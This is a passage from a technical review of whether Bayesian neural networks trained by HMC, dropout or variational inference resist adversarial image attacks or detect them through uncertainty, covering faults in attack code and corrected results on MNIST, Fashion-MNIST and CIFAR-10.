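Next they sampled a Bayesian LeNet with HMC and measured its mutual information on images decoded from an evenly spaced grid of codes. Mutual information had a strong negative correlation with density, and there were no visible "holes" where the model was falsely confident far from the data.

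This only partly supports the second condition. All the grid images came from the decoder, so they lie on a two-dimensional surface in 784-dimensional pixel space. An attacker can move off that surface in hundreds of directions, where the grid has no images.

The attack experiment does cover them. Gal and Smith used the momentum iterative method (MIM), which accumulates gradients over successive steps and had won a 2017 competition for adversarial attacks. As a control, they added random noise of the same size.

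| Model | Budget ρ | Attack changed the label | Noise changed the label | Average entropy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 |
| HMC | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary network | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |

At ρ = 0.2, the ordinary network misclassified nearly every image, with almost total confidence in its predictions. The BNN made far fewer errors, and its entropy rose with the attack budget. However, the entropy is an average over all images, including those on which the attack failed, so it does not show how confident the BNN was in its mistakes, which is what the theorem is about.

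The attack changed the BNN's label only 4 percentage points more often than noise did at ρ = 0.1, and 9 points more often at ρ = 0.2. Either there were few directions in which a perturbation of this size would change the BNN's label, or the attack was bad at finding them.

Gal and Smith drew a new network from the posterior at every gradient step, to imitate an infinite ensemble. This is a reason to suspect the attack, because each step followed the gradient of one network's loss, while the target was the average prediction of all the networks. MIM's accumulation smooths out some of the randomness, but it approximates an average of the separate losses. Feng and colleagues later found another group's code computing the gradient on a single randomly chosen network, and treated this as an error.

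Noise alone hurt the BNN much more than the ordinary network. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues similarly found that an HMC-sampled BNN was less robust than a MAP network to noise in directions where MNIST images hardly vary.

### When noise does more harm than an attack

Carbone and colleagues used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to test their theory that gradients cancel when averaged over the posterior. The average gradient shrank as they added posterior samples, and it shrank faster for HMC than for variational inference. They then attacked 500 test images with ρ = 0.1, averaging the loss gradients of 250 sampled networks. For comparison, they moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random.

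On MNIST, the HMC network classified 96.0% of the images correctly under FGSM and 97.0% under PGD, but only 85.0% under random changes. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 84.8%, 82.6% and 81.2%. Carbone and colleagues took these results as confirmation that vanishing gradients make the attacks ineffective.

The attacks were ineffective, but this does not show that the network is robust. The random changes are within the attack budget, so the network's robust accuracy on MNIST was at most 85%. PGD did less harm than these random changes, so it was not finding the worst case. It also did less harm than FGSM on MNIST, although it takes 15 steps and FGSM takes one.

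In their later paper, Bortolussi and colleagues repeat the experiment without the random control and report lower figures. They add the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, another gradient method. Each network has one hidden layer of 512 units, and the budget is 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
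| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |

The HMC networks appeared robust, but their accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits fell by 7 points. The attack formula in this paper still averages the gradients of separate losses. The paper does not cite Feng and colleagues' criticism of the earlier experiments.

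### Attacks that need no gradient

One way to tell a robust model from a broken gradient is to attack without the gradient. Two members of Carbone's team took part in such a test. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, used a genetic algorithm at the same MNIST budget of 0.1. It starts with a population of random patterns, each of which moves every pixel by +0.1 or −0.1. It scores a pattern by

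−log(averaged probability of the correct label)

The algorithm then compares randomly drawn pairs of patterns and keeps the higher scorer from each pair. It splices pairs of the remaining patterns together along a row or column of pixels, occasionally flips a pixel's sign, and repeats the process for many generations.

HMC networks were about 95% accurate under PGD on MNIST. The genetic algorithm made them misclassify up to 40% of the images on which gradient attacks had failed. On Fashion-MNIST, with ρ = 0.05, it improved on PGD by up to 30%. So PGD had missed adversarial examples at small budgets. Yuan and colleagues add that the HMC networks still did considerably better than ordinary networks usually do.

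They also trained an ordinary network to imitate the BNN's averaged predictions and attacked the imitation. On MNIST, the resulting images fooled the HMC networks considerably more often than images made by running PGD on the BNN itself. An attacker could therefore find directions that fool the BNN by using the imitation's gradient instead of the BNN's own.

Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) did no better than PGD against the HMC networks on MNIST. ZOO estimates the same gradient that PGD computes, by changing the input slightly and observing how the output changes. If the output is flat around the image, or rounding makes it look flat, ZOO gets no more useful information than PGD. Bortolussi and colleagues report that BNNs also resist ZOO much better than ordinary networks do, and take this as evidence of robustness beyond gradient attacks, but such flatness could also explain the result.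 Flatness affects the genetic algorithm less because it starts with the largest changes allowed.

### What was wrong with the attack code

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind the BNN robustness claims. They found three faults in the code of Carbone and colleagues, each of which can make a vulnerable model look robust.

One fault is in what the attack averages. The code averaged the gradients of the networks' separate losses instead of their predictions. To see the difference, let p be the probability that one network gives the true class, and let z be the corresponding log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The influence of that network's z on the attack is proportional to

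1 − p, if one averages the losses

p(1 − p), if one takes the loss of the averaged prediction

Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9 to the true class, so their average is 0.455. An attack that averages the losses gives the networks weights of 0.99 and 0.1, or about 10 to 1. It mostly pushes the network it has already fooled, which can lower the average by at most another 0.005. The correct attack uses weights of 0.0099 and 0.09, or about 1 to 9. It mostly pushes the network that still gives the right answer, which can lower the average by up to 0.45.

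Averaging the losses is less harmful when the attacker aims for a particular wrong label. The average log-probability of that label is never higher than the log of its average probability, so raising the first raises a lower bound on the second. Bekasov and Murray used a bound of this kind for the first 300 steps, where it is numerically more stable, and then switched to the averaged prediction. Averaging the losses gives no such guarantee when the attacker only wants to lower the probability of the true label.

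Another fault is a second softmax. The softmax function turns a network's class scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. A BNN has to apply it before averaging, so its output is already a list of probabilities. Standard attack software expects raw scores and applies softmax again. With two classes, this turns a probability of 0.99 into

e^0.99 / (e^0.99 + e^0.01) ≈ 0.73

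and with ten classes, even complete certainty becomes 0.23. The loss can then barely tell a confident answer from a doubtful one. For two classes and a single averaged prediction, the sign of the gradient stays the same, so the mistake by itself should hardly affect FGSM. With ten classes it also changes the gradient's direction somewhat.

The remaining fault is numerical. The networks had very large scores before the softmax. If one class's score exceeds all the others by more than about 104, the other classes' probabilities are too small for single-precision arithmetic and become exactly zero, and so does the gradient. Feng and colleagues found zero gradients for a large fraction of the images. They fixed this by dividing the scores by 100 while making the adversarial examples, then tested those examples on the original network.

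This fault would explain why noise did more harm than the attack. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, and the sign of zero is zero. FGSM therefore leaves an image with a zero gradient unchanged, while random noise changes every pixel.

It may also explain why, among the more than 1,000 networks that Carbone and colleagues trained, the more accurate HMC networks were also more robust, the reverse of the pattern for ordinary networks. Networks that fit the data better often have larger gaps between their class scores. If the more accurate networks were also the ones with zero gradients, the attack would have failed most often on them.

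With all the faults corrected, the HMC network classified 95.9% of unaltered MNIST digits correctly, 11.6% under FGSM and 2.19% under PGD. Feng and colleagues corrected the faults together, so we cannot tell from these figures how much each one affected accuracy.

### The budget changed too

The 97.0% and 2.19% figures come from attacks of different strengths. Carbone and colleagues used ρ = 0.1 and 15 steps of PGD. Feng and colleagues used 40 steps and describe breaking the network at ρ = 0.3, which is the standard budget for MNIST and the default in the original attack code. An attacker who can change each pixel by three times as much will do much more damage, whether or not the code has faults.

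The true accuracy at ρ = 0.1 is probably well above 2.19%. Even the ordinary network in Bortolussi and colleagues' table, which has no averaging to hinder the attack, kept 33.4% accuracy under PGD at that budget. But 97.0% is too high, because random noise alone lowered the network's accuracy to 85.0%, and the genetic algorithm fooled similar networks at the same budget.

The comparison is fairer on Fashion-MNIST, where both groups used ρ = 0.1. Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% accuracy under PGD for their HMC network, while Feng and colleagues measured 6.7% for one of their own. The two networks have different architectures, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Feng and colleagues found the same coding errors in a 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues, which had reported 40% for HMC on Fashion-MNIST at this budget. They put the corrected figure at around 6%.

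Feng and colleagues also varied the budget from very small values to the standard ones. At small budgets, robust accuracy depended heavily on the random seed and on settings such as prior variance and training length. They plotted the range of results for each type of network and found no marked advantage for BNNs over ordinary networks at any budget. This comparison is the best answer to the objection that a budget of 0.3 is too severe a test, but it covers BNNs in general, and the results for HMC alone might differ.

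Earlier evidence pointed in the same direction. According to Feng and colleagues, Arno Blaas's 2021 doctoral thesis compared an HMC-sampled BNN with an ordinary network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and observed no difference in robustness.

### A corrected test of HMC

Feng and colleagues then trained their own BNNs. They assumed that the attacker knows the model completely and can sample from its posterior. Each attack step averages the predictions of 10 sampled networks before taking the gradient, and the final test averages 100. They recommend checking throughout an attack that the gradients have not vanished, and raising the perturbation budget if a model seems robust. A model that still seems robust at a very large budget probably has a hidden numerical problem, since such a budget lets the attacker change the image in almost any way.

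The table compares their HMC network with an ordinary network of the same convolutional design.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC (ρ = 0.3) | 99.26% | 21.4% | 0.57% |
| MNIST, ordinary (ρ = 0.3) | 99.34% | 37.2% | 1.10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC (ρ = 0.1) | 92.3% | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary (ρ = 0.1) | 92.3% | 34.7% | 8.0% |

HMC gave no protection against attacks that change the predicted label. Its accuracy was lower than the ordinary network's in all four attacks, by almost 16 points under FGSM on MNIST and by less than 2 points in the other three. PGD needed only the correct gradient. Averaging may have cancelled some of the gradient, but enough remained to guide the attack.

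### Could the model tell that it was under attack?

Gal and Smith's theorem allows an attack to change the predicted label as long as the model is unsure, so changed labels alone do not contradict it. To test whether the model is unsure about attacked images, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of unaltered and attacked images, let the model reject the inputs with the highest predictive entropy, and measured accuracy on the rest. They repeated this at each whole-number rejection rate from 0% to 99%. The average selective accuracy is the mean of the 100 results.

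Suppose the model gets every unaltered image right and every attacked one wrong. If its uncertainty is unrelated to the attack, accuracy stays at 50% at every rejection rate. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first, and the worst possible one rejects all the unaltered images first. Feng and colleagues give the corresponding scores as 87.5% and 12.5%, which treats accuracy as changing in a straight line up to a rejection rate of one half. In fact, after rejecting a share r of the images, the perfect detector's accuracy is 0.5/(1 − r), which curves. The exact averages are

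best: 0.5 + 0.5 ln 2 ≈ 84.7%

worst: 0.5 − 0.5 ln 2 ≈ 15.3%

The difference matters little for HMC, but it shows that some other models in the study, which scored between 15.2% and 15.5%, did as badly as possible.

Feng and colleagues designed a stronger attack, PGD+, for this test. It uses 40 steps to change the predicted label and another 40 to lower the model's uncertainty, all within the original budget. Against PGD+, HMC scored 60.2% on MNIST and 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST. The approximate methods scored between 17% and 29% on the two datasets.

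The results for HMC are mixed, although Feng and colleagues conclude that all the methods failed. On MNIST, HMC's uncertainty still helped to separate attacked images from ordinary ones, even though the attacker was trying to hide them. On Fashion-MNIST, rejecting images at random would have worked better than using HMC's uncertainty. HMC did much better than the approximations on both datasets, so the quality of inference seems to matter for uncertainty, even if it made no difference to the labels.

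They also measured the negative log-likelihood, which is −log of the probability the model gives to the true label. It gives a rough idea of how confident the mistakes were. Averaged over the accepted images and all rejection rates, it was 4.45 for HMC on MNIST under PGD+. About 40% of the accepted answers were wrong, and the right ones add almost nothing, so each accepted error contributes about 11 on average. That corresponds to a probability of e⁻¹¹, or about 0.00002, for the true label. For 100 networks to average 0.00002, none of them can give the true label a probability above 0.002.

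If that average is typical, nearly every sampled network misclassified the same altered image, though they might have given it different wrong labels. The theory relies on some of the networks still classifying such images correctly, and hardly any did on these.

Feng and colleagues also tested the other half of Gal and Smith's definition, confident answers to inputs unlike the data. They showed the MNIST network a mixture of digits and pictures of clothing, and altered the clothing pictures to make the network less uncertain about them. HMC's average selective accuracy was 83.9% before the attack, which is nearly perfect, and 47.2% after it. With the datasets swapped, it fell from 77.6% to 45.1%. The approximate methods fell to between 15% and 21%, so HMC again did best, but it still tended to reject valid images before altered outliers.

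These scores depend on the order in which the model rejects images, not on whether its confidence passes 90%. A model could rank attacked images badly and still give none of them a confident label. The most direct test of the theorem would be to count an HMC network's confident errors at a fixed ε, which none of these studies did.

### How exact was the HMC?

If these samples were far from the true posterior, the failures would be weak evidence about an ideal BNN. Feng and colleagues used 10,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images to save memory. They discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100. They report around 96% test accuracy for this setup, but their main results list 99.26% for HMC on MNIST, so the description may not match the network in those results.

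For each sample, HMC simulated the sliding particle for 20 steps of size 0.001, a total time of 0.02. How far the particle travels in that time relative to the posterior's width is easiest to calculate for a weight that the data leave undetermined, such as one attached to an always-black corner pixel. If its prior is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the particle has unit mass, the correlation between one sample and the next is cos(0.02/σ). Over 100 samples the correlation becomes

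cos(0.02/σ)¹⁰⁰

For σ = 1 this is 0.98, so the last sample has nearly the same value as the first. For σ = 0.1 it is 0.13, so the chain explores this weight reasonably well. With a broad prior, the 100 networks would therefore have nearly the same values for the weights whose variety is supposed to cancel the gradients. This objection does not apply to a narrow prior.

Each sample took about 20 passes over the reduced training set, whereas Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used up to tens of thousands. Feng and colleagues say that larger HMC networks would need a supercomputer, so the robustness of such networks remains an open question.

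Bortolussi and colleagues used all 60,000 images and ran HMC for 25 times as much simulated time per sample, with 20 steps of size 0.025. But they paired this more thorough sampling with the weaker attack, which uses averaged loss gradients. Nobody in this dispute has combined long HMC runs with a correct attack on the averaged prediction.

Better sampling would not necessarily improve robustness. A sampler that explores the undetermined weights more fully would bring the average gradient closer to zero, but it would also let input changes in the directions corresponding to those weights disturb every network in the average, the weakness that Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found.

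Linear models avoid most of these doubts because HMC can sample them well. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) used HMC on three datasets to compare an ordinary posterior with one that accounts for attacks during training. With ρ = 0.1, the attack raised the ordinary posterior's average loss on the abalone data from 1.159 to 1.254, while the robust posterior's loss under attack was 1.218. The gap was smaller on the other two datasets. Sound inference therefore left some vulnerability that a different training objective could reduce, though a regression experiment can't show whether attacks cause confident misclassification.

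Later work on neural networks has not always used better sampling. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) adopts the PGD+ attack for MNIST, but its networks use variational inference. *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes exact sampling as computationally demanding and poorly suited to large models, partly because each step uses the whole training set. Sommer and Rügamer are more optimistic. They agree that older samplers often got stuck in regions of low probability and that HMC was slow and hard to configure in high dimensions, but the faster methods they describe could make a larger test practical.

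## Dropout and variational inference under attack

HMC is too slow for large networks, so researchers usually use Monte Carlo dropout or variational inference. Both methods approximate the posterior with a distribution from a simple family. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt et al., 2019) describes two ways this can fail. The family may contain no distribution that predicts similarly to the posterior, or training may fail to find one that does.

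### Too little uncertainty between clusters of data

Foong and colleagues began with networks that have one hidden layer of n ReLU units and a single numerical output:

f(x) = w₁·max(0, a₁(x)) + … + wₙ·max(0, aₙ(x)) + b

Each aᵢ is a linear function of the input. In their dropout model, the first layer is fixed and dropout switches the hidden units on and off independently, which makes the output weights random. The variance of the output is then

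Var f(x) = Var(w₁)·max(0, a₁(x))² + … + Var(wₙ)·max(0, aₙ(x))² + Var(b)

Each squared term is zero on one side and curves upwards on the other, so it is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. Between any two points, a convex function never rises above the larger of its values at those points. So if the network is nearly certain at two clusters of data, it must be nearly certain everywhere on the straight lines between them.

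The smallest example has two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose output weights both have variance 1. If the output bias b is fixed, the output has variance x². With data clusters at −1 and 1, the variance is 1 at each cluster and 0 halfway between them, so the network's uncertainty is lowest where there is no data.

Mean-field variational inference gives every weight in both layers its own independent Gaussian. Foong and colleagues proved a weaker limit for this case: the variance at a point between two others is at most the sum of the variances at those two. The proof covers only certain lines, such as those through the origin, and only points closer to the origin than both endpoints. In their experiments, lines between random points behaved similarly.

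The fault comes from treating the weights as independent. In the exact posterior, one weight can rise while another falls, which leaves the prediction at the data unchanged but changes it elsewhere. Independent weights cannot compensate for each other this way, so predictions at the data can be certain only if every weight that affects them is certain too. No choice of prior, regulariser or optimiser can fix this, because the theorems depend only on the family of distributions.

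Foong and colleagues checked whether exact inference has the same fault by fitting networks with 50 hidden units to two separate clusters of data. HMC and the corresponding Gaussian process gave almost identical results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than on them. Dropout and mean-field inference were as confident between the clusters as on them. ReLU priors can themselves leave too little uncertainty in such gaps, as the test on two concentric rings showed, but in this experiment the overconfidence came from the approximate inference.

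The limits restrict a classifier less than a regression model, because a classifier's score can vary a lot at a training point and still give a confident prediction if its mean is large enough. With a probit link and roughly Gaussian scores, a mean of 10 and a variance of 9 give a probability of 0.999. If the mean falls to 3 in the gap and the variance stays at 9, the probability falls to 0.83, which is consistent with the theorems. But if a dropout network's variance is only 0.1 at both clusters, its variance in the gap can't exceed 0.1, and a mean of 3 then gives a probability of 0.998. The variance would have to exceed 4.5 to bring that probability below 0.9.

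Depth removes the limit in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, both families can match any continuous mean and variance arbitrarily closely over a bounded region. The exception is dropout that also switches off inputs, because such a network, at any depth, cannot have near-zero variance at two points where its mean outputs are very different.

Training may not find a good match. Foong and colleagues observed similar faults in deeper networks trained by variational inference. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more encouraging example, in which a mean-field network with one hidden layer showed little uncertainty between clusters, but one with three layers of 100 units showed a significant amount, although still less than HMC.

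Other approximations that need little compute can do better. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that the decades-old linearised Laplace approximation estimated uncertainty between clusters of data far better than mean-field inference did. It scales less well, and it had problems with ReLU units, so the experiments used tanh. The paper also found that the standard regression benchmarks do not test for this kind of uncertainty, which may be why this fault in mean-field inference had attracted little attention.

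### Holes in dropout's uncertainty

Gal and Smith had already seen a similar fault in image classifiers. On MNIST, they decoded images from a grid of two-number codes, as in their Manifold MNIST test, and compared the mutual information that dropout and HMC gave for them. The two methods' values were correlated, but dropout had "holes" far from the data, where its mutual information was zero and HMC's was not.

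Smith and Gal show an image from one such hole, a meaningless shape that a dropout network confidently classified as a 2. They attribute the holes to variational inference, which tends to fit a single peak of the posterior because the Kullback–Leibler divergence it minimises heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has little, but hardly penalises missing a peak.

Gal and Smith used the holes to design an attack that needs no gradients. The attacker measures the model's uncertainty at each grid point, then decodes the low-uncertainty points that are farthest from any training image. Of the garbage images made this way, 76% received a probability above 0.9 for some digit, compared with 60% for images made with a one-step gradient attack. Gal and Smith generated only 15 images, so the difference is about two images. But even a few such images show that the dropout network violates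 the second condition.

To cover more of the posterior's peaks, Gal and Smith trained several dropout networks from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions. This filled some of the holes. An ensemble of ordinary networks, without dropout, had larger gaps. The momentum iterative method changed the label as follows:

| MNIST model | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.175 |
|---|---|---|
| One dropout network | 37% | 91% |
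| Four dropout networks | 26% | 79% |

The ensemble helped at both budgets, but the attack still succeeded on about four images in five at the larger one. Smith and Gal note that such an ensemble approximates the posterior well only if the posterior consists of many peaks of about equal weight and training reaches each about equally often.

Gal and Smith also tested whether an ensemble could recognise attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen unattacked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. With mutual information as the measure of uncertainty, a single dropout network scored 0.63 and an ensemble of five scored 0.77. They report that stronger attacks fooled this model.

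### Early detectors based on uncertainty

The idea of using dropout to detect attacks is older than the theorem. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and measured the variance of the outputs. Smith and Gal later showed that this variance is the leading term in a series for the mutual information. Feinman and colleagues combined the variance with an estimate of how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the image in the network's last hidden layer. The combined detector had an AUC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN.

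Their results for individual attacks already contained a warning. The table gives the share of images whose dropout uncertainty rose under attack.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Iterated FGSM, stopping at the first wrong label | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Iterated FGSM, continuing well past that point | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% |

An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image near the boundary between two classes, where the sampled networks still disagree. If the attacker keeps going, the networks start to agree on the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the predictions for 96% of the images were then no more uncertain than before the attack, even though the attacker had not tried to evade detection. The combined detector still caught most of these images because the density estimate fell for 98.8% of them.

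In the same month, *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017), by Yingzhen Li and Yarin Gal, reported that attacked dropout networks gave wrong labels but were very uncertain about them. They presented this as an initial result.

Carlini and Wagner's survey, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), tested Feinman and colleagues' detectors against an attacker who knew about them. On MNIST, dropout uncertainty caught 96% of the images altered by two simple attacks, with fewer than 1% false alarms. It caught 75% of images made with the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, and 95% on CIFAR-10, when the attack ignored the detector.

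The attackers' first attempt to fool the classifier and the detector together failed because the two parts of their objective differed too much in scale for gradient descent to balance them. The detector still caught 60% of the images. The attackers then drew a set of random dropout masks, treated each as a fixed network, and searched for an image that all of these networks mislabeled in the same way. When the networks agree, their outputs vary little, so the attack needs no separate uncertainty term. This attack fooled the detector 98% of the time.

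The attack needed larger changes than one on an undefended network. On MNIST, the average ℓ2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is nearly large enough to notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose fivefold to 1.1, still far too small to see. Carlini and Wagner therefore called dropout the only one of the ten defences they tested that was "not completely broken". This explains why Smith and Gal could cite the survey as a partial success for dropout while Feng and colleagues cite it as a refutation.

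Carlini and Wagner explain why dropout makes a network harder to attack by comparing it with transfer between networks. To fool a network under any dropout mask, an image must exploit a weakness that all the masked networks share, just as an image made on one network can fool another only if both share the weakness it exploits. In their test, 90% of the adversarial images made on one MNIST network also fooled a second network trained on different images. Dropout therefore removes the weaknesses specific to one mask but leaves the shared ones.

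Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared dropout with three other approximate methods on MNIST. They attacked the averaged prediction, which is the right target, but used only FGSM, a weak attack. Accuracy fell sharply for all four methods while uncertainty rose, whether measured by predictive entropy, mutual information or how often the sampled networks disagreed with the majority. They concluded that BNNs could be considered for detecting attacks. But Carlini and Wagner had advised against relying on FGSM alone because most defences that detect it fail against stronger attacks.

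### Faults in the cats-and-dogs experiment

Smith and Gal used stronger attacks and more realistic images. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and an output layer, and trained the new layers to tell cats from dogs. The detector had to distinguish attacked photographs from ordinary ones and ones with random noise.

With mutual information, the AUC for detecting attacked photographs was 0.73 against iterated FGSM and 0.66 against the momentum method, at a perturbation budget of 5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. With predictive entropy, it was 0.07 and 0.05, so the network was nearly always more certain about an attacked photograph than about an unattacked one. Smith and Gal took this as evidence that mutual information is the right measure, since many ordinary photographs seemed ambiguous to the model.

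They also concluded that dropout networks are harder to attack, but their figures for this experiment do not support that. The iterative attacks changed the dropout network's label for 90–92% of photographs, compared with 74–76% with dropout switched off at prediction time.

Feng and colleagues examined the code and found faults that made the detector look better than it was. One involved batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values. During training it uses the average and spread of the current batch of images, but at test time it should use fixed values. The code left it in training mode and processed the ordinary, noisy and attacked photographs in separate batches. The network's output for one photograph therefore depended on the others in its batch, which could reveal whether the batch was ordinary, noisy or attacked.

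The noisy photographs were also faulty. Their pixel values ranged from 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to the range 0 to 1. Nearly every pixel became 0 or 1, so the noisy photographs all looked much alike, and the network had very little epistemic uncertainty about them. The detector was supposed to accept these images, so the low uncertainty made them easy to classify correctly.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that half of the images to be accepted were noisy ones, that all of these had lower mutual information than any attacked photograph, and that mutual information could not tell attacked photographs from ordinary ones at all. The AUC would then be

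0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

which is slightly higher than the best figure Smith and Gal reported.

The attack code also applied softmax twice, as the code of Carbone and colleagues did, and this weakened the attack. After Feng and colleagues corrected these faults, rejecting the most uncertain photographs no longer raised accuracy on the rest, even with the original ten-step attack. Mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. With a 40-step attack, the detector did worse than chance.

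The gradients became very small during the longer attack, so Feng and colleagues designed another attack to avoid this problem. They first attacked the network with dropout switched off, then used the result as the starting point for 40 steps that lowered the dropout network's uncertainty. This attack reduced accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector.

Gal and Smith used the same experimental set-up for their ensemble test on cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues do not report rerunning that test, so its AUC of 0.77 may be too high for the same reasons.

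### Three approximations against the same attacks

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks with dropout, mean-field variational inference and function-space variational inference (FSVI), which they describe as the state of the art for uncertainty in BNNs. FSVI compares the approximate posterior with the prior by the functions they produce, whereas mean-field inference compares them by their weights.

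The table below gives each network's accuracy under attacks on the averaged prediction. On unaltered images, all of them were about as accurate as an ordinary network, scoring over 99% on MNIST, 92–93% on Fashion-MNIST and 93–95% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks are ResNet-18s, which are larger than the small convolutional networks used for the other two datasets.

| Method | MNIST, ρ = 0.3: FGSM | PGD | Fashion-MNIST, ρ = 0.1: FGSM | PGD | CIFAR-10, ρ = 8/255: FGSM | PGD |
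|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 10.2% | 0.5% | 18.5% | 5.4% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Mean-field | 2.6% | 0.6% | 14.0% | 5.5% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| FSVI | 41.9% | 0.6% | 23.9% | 5.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 37.2% | 1.1% | 34.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 4.7% |

Under PGD, every method did worse than random guessing among the ten classes. The approximations differed much more under FGSM, where FSVI was 20 points more accurate than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10. That advantage shrank to half a point under PGD, so most of FSVI's apparent robustness was due to FGSM being a weaker attack that takes only one step.

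Feng and colleagues also repeated the attack on the mean-field MNIST network of Carbone and colleagues, who had reported 93.8% accuracy under PGD. With the code corrected, accuracy fell to 0.07%. As with HMC, the new attack also had a larger budget, so the correction does not account for the whole drop.

### Attacks on the label also fool the uncertainty

An approximate BNN could still be useful if its uncertainty were high on the images it misclassifies. The next table gives the average selective accuracy on equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images. If the network misclassifies every attacked image, random rejection scores about 50%, and the worst possible detector scores about 15%. PGD is designed only to change the predicted label, while PGD+ is designed to then lower the uncertainty as well.

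| Data and method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST, mean-field | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, FSVI | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, mean-field | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FSVI | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, mean-field | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
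| CIFAR-10, FSVI | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

Uncertainty was a useful warning of FGSM attacks. The FSVI network for CIFAR-10 labelled 43.9% of the attacked images correctly, so rejecting images at random would have scored about 69%. Rejecting them by uncertainty scored 85.2%. This agrees with what Rawat and colleagues saw in 2017.

PGD reversed the result. Although the attack did not target uncertainty, it left the attacked images with lower uncertainty than the ordinary ones, so the detector mostly rejected ordinary images. Feinman and colleagues' longest attack had done the same on CIFAR-10. This is the effect Smith and Gal had pointed out, in which a confident wrong answer has both low predictive entropy and low mutual information. Targeting the uncertainty directly made a large difference only for the mean-field and FSVI networks on MNIST.

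HMC again did better than the approximations, scoring 63.2% on MNIST and 47.7% on Fashion-MNIST under PGD. Feng and colleagues also suggest that FSVI is more robust than the two older approximations on ResNet-18 networks. But on CIFAR-10 under PGD+, all three scored within half a point of each other.

Some of these failures are confident errors of the kind that Gal and Smith's theorem rules out for an ideal model. The approximate networks were almost certain about ordinary MNIST digits and even more certain about many of the attacked ones. In a typical accepted error for dropout under PGD+, the true label's probability is about one in a million, by the same calculation that gives 20 in a million for HMC.

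Inputs from outside the training distribution were no harder to disguise. Feng and colleagues repeated their digits-and-clothing test with CIFAR-10 photographs as the valid inputs and altered SVHN house numbers as the outliers. Before the attack, the three methods scored between 77.5% and 80.5%, close to the best possible. FGSM lowered these scores by at most about 6 points. PGD lowered all three to about 15.3%, which means the networks rejected nearly all the valid photographs before any of the house numbers.

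An attacker can also make a network's uncertainty estimates useless without changing any predicted label. Feng and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv that raises the network's uncertainty about images it classifies correctly and lowers its uncertainty about images it misclassifies. The attack works on both dropout and ordinary networks, but the attacker has to know the true labels.

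All these detection results are for standard budgets. Feng and colleagues varied the budget when they measured accuracy, but they left its effect on detection to future research. At smaller budgets, an attack may change the label without making the sampled networks agree, so the uncertainty could still give a warning. The evidence on deep ensembles is also more limited, because Zeng and colleagues used only a single-step attack on one.

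### Why a good detector would be surprising

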